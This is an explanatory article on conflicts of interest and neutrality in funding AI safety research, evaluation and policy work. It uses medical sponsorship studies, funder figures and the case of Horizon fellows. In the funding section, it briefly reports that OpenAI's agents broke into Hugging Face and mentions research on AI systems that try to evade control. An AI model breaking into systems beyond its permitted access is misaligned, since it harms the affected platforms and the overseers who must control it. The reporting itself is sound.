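# Conflicts of interest and perceived neutrality in funding AI safety research and governance

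## What a conflict of interest is, and who pays for AI safety work

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, accident or a loss of human control. In related work, outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and review developers' claims about them, and policy institutes work out what laws and institutions the technology may need. Foundations, wealthy individuals, AI companies, governments and intergovernmental bodies pay for this work, and several of them have a stake in its findings. For example, a company may pay for a test of its own model, or a foundation may fund both research on a danger and the campaign to regulate it. People often call such arrangements conflicts of interest, and often mean it as an insult, so the term needs some care.

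The usual account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), Dennis Thompson of Harvard University distinguishes a primary interest, which is whatever a professional's duties exist to serve, from secondary interests such as money, prestige or a favour to a friend. The primary interest is the patient's health for a doctor and sound results for a researcher. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one. In AI testing, the evaluator's primary interest is an accurate finding about the model, and the hope of another contract from the developer is a secondary one. Wanting the contract is not wrong, but it becomes a problem if it counts for more than accuracy when the evaluator decides what to report.

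This definition does not refer to motives. A conflict is a risk that people have learned to recognise from similar cases, as Thompson later put it in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), and it exists whether or not the person gives way to it. He leaves motives out for practical reasons, because investigating them would be intrusive, outsiders could rarely reach a confident answer, and the people who make the decisions do not always know their own motives. He also answers researchers who want others to judge their results and ignore their finances. Most people who rely on the results cannot check them, he says, and those who can may not finish until the damage is done. This argument is especially strong in AI, because hardly anyone outside a company can rerun a test on a model it has not released.

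If the money does distort the judgement, Thompson no longer calls it merely a conflict of interest, but something else, perhaps negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery. According to *Understanding “interests”* (Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, 2025), lawyers already treat a conflict this way, as a structural fact to declare and manage without shame, whereas doctors tend to take talk of one as an attack on their character.

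Conflicts also come in degrees. Thompson would ask how large the secondary interest is relative to the recipient's normal income or budget, how long and close the relationship has been, and how much discretion the work allows. He would also ask how much harm a biased judgement could do, how far that harm would spread, and whether anyone without a conflict can review the decision. Some conflicts are worth accepting. For example, the scientist who discovered a treatment may be the only person able to help design a valid trial of it.

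### Kinds of conflict

Many ethics codes tell people to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. Thompson dislikes the phrase because it suggests that the appearance is less serious than the "actual" conflict, and that no actual conflict exists until somebody shows a bad motive. It also lets any uninformed suspicion count as a charge. His own standard is what a reasonable person who knew the publicly available facts would think.

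A narrower version of the distinction still holds despite this criticism. A perceived conflict is a tie that a reasonable outsider would think could sway the judgement, whether or not it does. If a foundation sells its AI shares and tells nobody, the financial conflict is gone, but the perceived one remains until the foundation discloses the sale.

A conflict can belong to a person or to an organisation. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, makes a similar distinction based on who receives the money. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of NICE's guidelines programme, reproduces the rules, under which a payment to an individual within the past twelve months is a "personal" interest, while a payment to a department that the individual runs is "non-personal". An evaluator that drew half its income from the companies it tests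 would have an institutional conflict even if no employee owned shares in them, and recusing one member of staff would not remove it.

The last division is between financial and non-financial conflicts. Rules mostly target money because, according to Thompson, it is easier to count, though no more corrupting than other temptations. In AI safety, non-financial conflicts could include an evaluator hoping for a job at the company whose model she is testing, or a grantmaker assessing an old friend's proposal. It is less clear whether ideology counts as a conflict of this kind.

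### Whether strong belief is a conflict

The question matters here because so many people enter the field out of conviction, and their donors give for the same reason. US federal agencies have little interest in funding research on alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values), so most nonprofits turn to donors who worry about the risks of transformative AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that these donors very often have strong ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources.

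Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that a belief is an interest and should not count as a conflict. They offer three rules of thumb for identifying a conflict. First, it must be possible in theory to eliminate it. An investigator can sell her shares but cannot undo her training. Second, the bias must run in a consistent direction. Industry money favours the industry's product, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. Third, a conflict can affect far more than one person's work, because a sponsor can amplify one viewpoint across a whole literature. Friendship and family ties meet the first two tests, so Bero and Grundy accept them as conflicts, though with narrower effects.

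They also worry about the consequences of counting belief as a conflict of interest. They cite an analysis of recusals from US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees over "intellectual conflicts of interest", which found that every recusal led to a decision that favoured industry and that the agency had excluded nobody for supporting a drug or device. In a 2005 Scottish case, a judge thought Imperial Tobacco's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the unpaid scientists who had spent their careers on the subject.

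Wiersma and colleagues disagree, arguing that reputation and status may motivate people more than money does, and that financial and non-financial motives are often intertwined. *Beyond Money*, a paper on doctors who refuse to provide treatments on grounds of conscience, applies this argument to moral conviction, since acting on it protects a person's integrity and earns them standing among people who share it. Similarly, NICE's rules count expressing a clear public opinion on the matter under review, or holding office in an advocacy group, as a personal interest. Wiersma and colleagues go further and doubt that anyone can rank interests as primary and secondary in the abstract, because modern professionals have so many duties at once.

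Bero and Grundy seem to have the better case that a belief alone is not a conflict of interest, since a rule that treated every conviction as a conflict would leave few people who knew the subject free to judge it. But their tests for a conflict also apply to noncommercial money. If a researcher's salary depends on a donor who supports only people worried about AI catastrophe, the researcher has a tie that he could in theory end, that pushes in one direction, and that extends to every other group the donor funds. His conviction is still only an interest, but the grant creates a conflict, whether the donor wants profit or hopes to prevent a disaster. The strength of that conflict is less clear, because the evidence Bero and Grundy cite comes from drug, tobacco, food and chemical companies.

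### Independence, impartiality and neutrality

Critics of a funding arrangement tend to run these three words together.

An evaluator is independent if the party it judges does not control or influence it. It is financially independent of a developer if it takes no money from the developer and its staff hold none of the developer's shares. This is independence in fact. If outsiders can see it, the evaluator also has independence in appearance. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wanted both for AI audits. Its *Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts that developers' own assessments are more mature and benefit from better access, but says that they are unlikely to be enough and that public trust in the results requires independent evaluators.

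Impartiality means applying the same standard to everyone. A company's in-house tester is impartial if she fails her employer's model on the same test she would use to fail a rival's, even though she is not independent of the company.

A neutral party has no preferred outcome in a dispute. A donor who owns no AI shares but campaigns for a law to license AI developers is independent of the companies but not neutral about the law. This distinction matters in AI safety because the largest donors can often make a strong case that they are independent of AI companies, but a much weaker case that they are neutral.

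### Who pays, and whom

Philanthropy is the best documented source of funding. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which supports policy groups as well as research. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

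The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is a grant platform and appears in its own list. Many of the numbers are Manifund's best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
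| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also makes for-profit investments | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Vehicle for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | New joint fund; Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the backers | $0 | $45M |
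| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | Smaller grantmakers | about $7M | about $33M |

AI companies also pay for safety work, sometimes in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised UK researchers computing it valued at $250 million over five years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, set up a safety fund of a little over $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be winding it down. These sums exclude what companies spend on their own safety teams. That spending may be large, since Transformer says companies increasingly do safety research themselves.

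Government money is often combined with money from other sources. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each. Intergovernmental bodies such as the United Nations commission panels and reports with money they must first raise from member states and donors.

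Research groups receive the largest single grants. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that may try to evade it. Evaluators that receive funding include METR and Apollo Research. Among policy institutes, Coefficient has supported the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and work at RAND. Official panels can also depend indirectly on a donor's money. For example, the 2025 International AI Safety Report cited the research group Epoch AI, which has since received a $68 million renewal from Coefficient.

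An organisation may also change roles. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate. At the time, Redwood had a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient for research on AI control, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out.

### How concentrated the money is

By simple division, Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 giving in Manifund's list and about 54% of what Manifund expects for 2026. The share falls only because other funders are expected to give more. Counting by donor instead of by organisation raises the 2026 share, because Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round that year.

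In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving describes itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source, and that it has occasionally matched other donors' gifts to help grantees achieve this.

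Jack Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes a better test than market share: could anyone else become a grantee's main funder if the current one withdrew? He thinks that often nobody could. He recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He grants that spreading the money across more funders also has drawbacks. New foundations would hire away scarce grantmakers, and a harmful project is more likely to find a willing funder when more of them can act alone. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and a small fund, so he would gain if readers took his advice, and he tells them to discount it accordingly.

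Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding is uncertain because the underlying totals disagree. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the organisation's 2024 funding at $63.6 million, while Open Philanthropy's own figure is $168 million. Open Philanthropy has also estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, which implies a field of $450 million to $750 million. Depending on which figures one uses, its share in 2024 was anywhere from 8% to 37%.

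AI safety funding is hard to measure partly because it is unclear what counts as AI safety. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two of Coefficient's public grant lists. One of these is for a fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general, and the lists omit some grants. In Trace, its larger database, Manifund uses AI for most of the sorting by cause and fills in guesses for funders that do not report. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, assigned each of 89 organisations one or two causes based on its website.

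Funding totals may also count a three-year grant in full in the year it is approved, and may include money that has been promised but not yet paid. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

It is also hard to say whose money a grant is. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million, and BlueDot makes its own grants, so adding up both organizations' grants would count some dollars twice. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from dozens of other funders they advise. Counting by donor would credit that extra money to those funders, while counting by who directs the money would add it to Coefficient's share.

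### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

To judge whether a grant, a test or a UN panel involves a conflict of interest, and how serious it is, it helps to ask the same four questions: who pays, who chooses, who can stop the work, and who gains from the answer. The amounts of money involved are not enough to settle either point.

The answers may be different parties. In the Hugging Face investigation, Coefficient was paying for much of Redwood's work, but OpenAI chose the investigators. One Redwood scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, so OpenAI presumably could have ended the visit early. OpenAI would have benefited from a mild report, while Redwood might have benefited from an alarming one, because its whole field of research is AI systems that slip out of control. These interests would have favored opposite conclusions, and neither shows that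 the investigators got anything wrong.

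## Whether funding changes findings, and whether it changes trust in them

Funding can change what researchers find, and knowing who provided it can change whether people believe them. Either effect can occur without the other. A company could pay for a fair test that nobody trusts, or a well-liked foundation could bias a whole literature without anyone noticing. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from medicine, where researchers have spent about 25 years sorting trials by who paid for them.

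### Sponsored trials in medicine

The main source on findings is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated it in 2017. The review includes 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other backers. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The figures below are risk ratios, meaning how often something happened in the sponsored studies divided by how often it happened in the rest.

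| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favoured the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favoured the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | Low |
| Harms results favoured the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | Very low |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | No rating in the abstract |

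If half of the independent studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to support a claim either way.

Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. Lundh's team checked how the studies assigned patients to treatments, whether they concealed the assignment, how well they followed patients up and whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on all of these, and were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment). But such checks mostly cover whether researchers ran a given trial properly, not whether the rival drug was weak or whether the company left other trials unpublished. Medical Xpress (2017) quotes Lisa Bero, who co-wrote both this review and the argument that belief is not a conflict of interest, as saying that there was no validated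 way to detect these biases.

Sponsored trials could come out better even if the money changed nothing, because companies may choose to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by examining psychiatric drugs, where different funders have often tested the same two drugs against each other. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. The gap was 39% among pairs of drugs that had at least one trial without a commercial sponsor, and 83% in comparisons among industry trials only, where rival manufacturers have opposing interests.

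Most of the effect seems to come from unpublished trials. Oostrom found 77 of them, and adding them to her data cut the effect by 20%. Many more are probably missing. In her rough calculations, the effect fell by about half or by about 90%, depending on how many she assumed were missing. The design features she could measure, such as dosage and the severity of patients' illness, explained only about 4% of the effect, but the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so trial design may still matter.

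The pattern extends beyond psychiatric drugs. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the research. The pattern may persist in more recent work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials that industry alone funded and in 85 of 106 that it funded with others. This is weaker evidence, because heavily cited trials are likely to be the successful ones and the comparison leaves out trials with no industry money.

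### How money gets into a result

Funding can change findings without the funder asking for a false result. According to TranspariMED (2017), Lundh's team pointed to the framing of questions and the selective reporting of favourable results as two of the ways this can happen.

The tobacco industry is the best-known example of a funder choosing which questions get studied. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that the industry's Council for Tobacco Research boasted in 1986 of spending more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of smoking on health. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous and favored research that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was sound.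 *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of funding "industrial distraction" and gives a more recent example, Coca-Cola's funding of research on how inactivity contributes to obesity.

Funders also choose the researcher. If scientists honestly disagree, a company can fund the ones whose views suit it without interfering in their work. Grants lead to publications and promotions, so these scientists become more prominent without anyone changing their mind or breaking a rule. Similarly, a foundation that funds only people who are worried about AI could make worry more common in the literature than in the profession, even if every grantee is sincere and careful.

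The choice of comparison is harder to spot. Oostrom found that drug companies tend to test their own drugs against weaker ones. In social media research, the equivalent choice may be of a statistical threshold. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, accepted a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of the platform's benefits to wellbeing. A collaboration on possible harms to the 2020 election used a stricter threshold, so a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform did not count as significant. The election researchers were correcting for many comparisons, which is often good practice, so the complaint is about the inconsistency between the studies. An AI evaluator has similar discretion over which older model to compare a new one with, how hard to push the model to show what it can do, and what score to call dangerous.

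Some results are never published. The James Lind Library, a site on the history of fair tests of treatments, describes a study by Chan and colleagues that compared 274 trial protocols from a Danish ethics committee with the resulting papers. The study found that trial researchers had reported outcomes selectively and denied suppressing data despite clear evidence that they had. Companies can also withhold internal research entirely. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children who used its virtual reality products. Meta says any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

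The last way funding can affect research is through self-censorship, which leaves the least evidence because there may be no rejected proposal or unpublished paper to find. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", but they think academics may adjust their plans to a funder's views without being told anything. Lewars's anecdote about groups wondering what Coefficient would think suggests that a philanthropic funder can also have this effect, although considering a funder's opinion is also part of ordinary planning.

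### Company money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla used the tobacco history as a guide to what to look for in AI. They went through the CVs of computer science faculty at four leading universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto) and found 49 who had published on AI ethics. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received money from a large technology company at some point. If PhD funding and past jobs count too, the figure is 32 of 33.

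These numbers are weak evidence about ethics research in particular, because the share was the same among all AI faculty at the same universities. Of the 83 with known funding, 48 had taken company money, which is also 58%. Companies may therefore have been funding AI researchers in general. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, since the tobacco industry's motives became clear only after lawsuits led to the release of its documents, and nothing similar has happened in the technology industry. They also accept that four elite universities may not be typical, and that the technology industry, unlike tobacco, is widely thought to have done more good than harm.

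*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) covers a much larger sample of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. These are minimum figures, because authors do not always acknowledge their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This suggests that company-funded work has more influence on the field, but not that its findings favour the company.

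The study closest to AI safety, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compares the topics that companies and universities study. It examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while most of the work on bias came from universities. The universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies overall, but they published 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8.

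Strauss and colleagues' results also call for caution, because they sorted papers by where the authors worked, not by who paid, and used keywords to count the papers on each risk. Universities hardly covered high-risk uses and effects either, with 6% of their papers on these topics against 4% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues blame this neglect on commercial incentives, but also on a preoccupation with existential risk that they think spread from companies to universities. If they are right about the preoccupation, donors who share it could narrow the choice of research questions as much as companies do.

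Social media research suggests how often readers are not told about researchers' ties to industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a preprint by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), examined 295 papers in leading journals. About 49% had an author with a recent company tie that the journal's rules covered, but only 20% showed a tie anywhere in the published article. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the company support, measured in years. Papers with ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation and rarer in research on how the platforms themselves work. Companies may have been steering attention towards users, but the pattern could also reflect what data they were willing to share, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause.

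Nobody seems to have compared the findings of AI safety researchers or evaluators by whether a company, a foundation or a government paid them. Claims that Coefficient's grants produce alarming research, or that company contracts produce reassuring evaluations, therefore rest on analogy and individual cases.

### Does the medical evidence apply to AI?

The medical studies were possible because clinical trials are so uniform. Two trials of an antidepressant may use the same rating scale and the same rival drug, and the published reports usually name the funder, so a researcher can sort them by funder and compare the results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have also required researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients, so others can see which trials never reported. Oostrom could find results for only 23% of 163 registered antidepressant trials.

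AI evaluation mostly has neither fixed endpoints nor a registry. Evaluators often design their own tests and revise them as models improve, and outsiders may not know that a test took place. Evaluators therefore have more discretion than medical researchers, and nobody can count the missing results, which is a reason to expect more bias than in medicine. Oostrom's sponsorship effect was smaller after medicine's registration rule came in, though other rules and norms were changing at the same time. Without a registry, AI evaluation today is more like medicine before 2005. But a registry might not be enough, because a company could try several designs in private and register the one that produced the result it wanted.

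However, testing a released AI model is often far cheaper and quicker for an outside researcher than running a late-stage drug trial, which costs about $35 million on average. If a company publishes a flattering result about a model that anyone can use, somebody may well contradict it. The ability to test released models helps much less with unreleased ones or with a company's internal records.

The direction of any bias is also harder to predict in AI safety research than in drug trials. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective. An AI company wants its model to look safe, but it also wants the model to look powerful, and a finding that the model can do something dangerous may help advertise it. An evaluator whose donors worry about catastrophe has some incentive to find evidence that one is likely. Opposing interests may balance a literature to some extent, but they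 do not make any single study neutral. The gap Oostrom found was widest among trials by rival companies.

So the 27% and 49% figures are not estimates for AI. The finding that individually sound studies can mislead as a set, if funders influence which ones people see, does apply to AI. An audit may be a better comparison than a drug trial, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that the way pollution auditors were chosen and paid affected what they reported. The lack of similar evidence in AI is not very reassuring, because the variety that gives evaluators so much discretion also makes bias hard to measure.

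### Whether readers trust sponsored work

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) ran the best-known experiment on trust, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They gave 503 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three made-up drugs, randomly varying each trial's rigor and funding disclosure. An NEJM blog post, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), gives the number of participants as 269, presumably those who replied.

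The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones. But when a drug company had funded a trial, they thought it was less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug, NEJM Clinician reports. They most trusted trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Industry funding lowered their opinion of good and bad trials by a similar amount, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012).

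This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought that a trial's credibility should depend more on its methods than on its funder, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard Law School. Their worry is reasonable if doctors can see a trial's methods and checking them reveals most of what can go wrong. The Cochrane review suggests that it does not, since sponsored trials passed the usual quality checks and still favoured the sponsor. Doctors may therefore be right to discount even a rigorous company trial, and Oostrom recommends a substantial discount. It is hard to know how large the discount should be. If doctors apply the same one to every company trial, a company gains little trust by registering its trials and publishing all of them.

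Other experiments have not found the same reaction. In a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, disclosing industry funding made no detectable difference to how reliable or relevant they thought a fictitious drug trial was. Psychiatrists who took money from drug companies or received visits from their representatives found it more credible than other psychiatrists did. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence. The results may differ because Kesselheim's participants knew the study was about funding disclosures, and so may have paid more attention to the funder than a busy doctor would. Readers seem to discount sponsored research sometimes, but not reliably.

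The general public may react differently from doctors. Kimin Eom of the Australian National University says a US-based study he worked on found that information about scientists' financial motives lowers trust in science. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports that a national panel of US adults, surveyed between 2023 and 2025, saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. According to ScienceBlog, AI scientists scored 2.79 on freedom from bias, while the others scored between 3.24 and 3.31.

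That survey compared fields of science and did not ask about funders, so the low score could have little to do with money. No known experiment has shown the same AI study, with different funders' names on it, to members of the public or to the officials who decide what to do with a safety evaluation. The officials' trust may matter more than the public's.

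## Funders who pay for both the research and the policy work

Coefficient Giving pays for research on the dangers of AI and for institutes that recommend what governments should do about them. It has also paid, through other organisations, for advisers inside government offices. Critics say that a funder that combines these roles cannot be neutral, and that the work it pays for therefore deserves less trust. Coefficient has no AI product to sell, so it is not quite comparable to a drug company that tests its own drug.

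### The argument step by step

1. The funder has a view about what governments should do.
2. It chooses many of the researchers who supply the evidence.
3. It also pays people or institutes that advise or staff the bodies that decide.
4. So when the evidence and the policy advice agree, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

A funder with a view is not neutral, whether or not it chooses the researchers and pays the advisers. Doing so matters because it affects how much anyone should rely on what the grantees say.

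Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that the country needs a law to license AI developers. A research group and a policy institute both tell her that it does. Each is three times as likely to say so if the country needs the law as if it does not. If they reached their views separately, her odds should go from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. If a donor picked the institute because it already agreed with the research group, the institute's support adds nothing, and her odds should only rise to 3:1, or 75%. If the donor picked both of them for their belief in licensing, she should stay at 50%. Real grantees probably fall between these extremes.

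Nobody in the example lies or takes orders from the donor. The argument depends only on selection, so a grantee does not refute it by showing that the donor never interfered. It removes some of the senator's reasons for thinking the law is a good idea, but does not show that the law is a bad one.

### What Coefficient wants

When it changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) openly argued that competition leads AI companies to underinvest in safety, because they gain from more powerful systems while other people bear the risks. It called safety and governance "classic cases for philanthropic investment". Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for projects in policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis that would help reduce catastrophic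 risks from advanced AI. Researchers who did not believe those risks existed would have had little reason to apply.

This view doesn't settle which law would solve the problem, though. Someone who worries about catastrophe could favour licences, compulsory testing, liability for developers or limits on chip exports, or could think that a bad law would be worse than none. Coefficient is more specific about housing, where it credits its grantees with leading the campaign for SB 79, a California law that will allow more homes. It names no AI law as a success in the same announcement. So the first premise is true only in a fairly weak form, because Coefficient wants governments to take AI risk seriously, but its grantees could still disagree about any particular bill.

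### Who picks the researchers

Coefficient's staff normally decide which researchers get its money. The main exception is a joint programme with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, in which Coefficient gives up that choice.

NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years to universities and non-profit research bodies. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to the programme, equal to a quarter of that total. NSF ran the peer review and made the awards, but Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and read the proposals and anonymous reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. Winners had to acknowledge both donors in their publications, and NSF shared the winners' progress reports with the donors.

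According to Cooper (2024), NSF announced in June 2024 that 11 projects would share $10.9 million. NSF says they include a Princeton project to monitor robots and self-driving cars, a Virginia Tech and Berkeley study of power systems, and theoretical work at Harvard on the near- and long-term safety of generative AI. Much of the list looks like ordinary engineering research, which one would not expect if a donor had chosen the winners because they feared catastrophe.

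The donors still had some say in the subject of the research. According to the call, the programme built on the "joint goals" of NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It excluded research that would make systems safer mainly by improving their general performance, and research on defending them against attackers. The tobacco industry's research council shows how much a funder can achieve just by choosing the questions, although nothing suggests that anyone designed the NSF programme to distract people from a danger.

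The programme was also small, since Open Philanthropy's $5 million is about 3% of what it committed to AI safety and related work in 2024 alone. The second premise is therefore true of most of Coefficient's grants, but it applies less clearly to the whole field, because Coefficient's share is uncertain and companies and universities do a lot of research without its help. A senator who hears only from grantees has more reason to worry than one who also reads other people's work.

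### Who advises the people who decide

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, received $97 million from Coefficient between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025, Coefficient granted $11.5 million over two years to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards and international governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

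The more controversial grants place people in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge for policy jobs, then pays them to work for a year or two in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy incubated the scheme and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then look for a mutual match with a host organisation. Most had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023.

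In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and each of his three main allies on AI had a fellow who worked on it or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan for AI licensing, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and on two congressional committees involved in AI rules. Critics cited by Politico feared that this network would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from more immediate rules that would constrain technology companies.

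Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" and that he had run the project independently. He said Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowships to influence specific policy outcomes. He also said, about fellows from AI companies, that some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there. One fellow had helped run a federal programme of free COVID tests and masks. Others worked on subjects such as auditing AI tools for equity, the kind of present-day problem the critics accuse the network of neglecting.

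This is a good answer to the charge that the donor controls the fellows, but a weaker one to the charge of selection bias, because Horizon still decides whom to admit. If most applicants come from circles that worry about AI catastrophe, congressional offices will hear that worry more often, even if nobody at Horizon mentions it. It is unclear whether this happens, because no public survey of the fellows' opinions seems to exist.

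Horizon now has other funders too. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, attributes $11.8 million of the $30.1 million that Horizon received between 2022 and 2024 to Good Ventures, or about 39%. That share is a minimum, because $7.5 million in 2024 came through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, and the filings name these two organizations instead of the donors whose accounts they manage.

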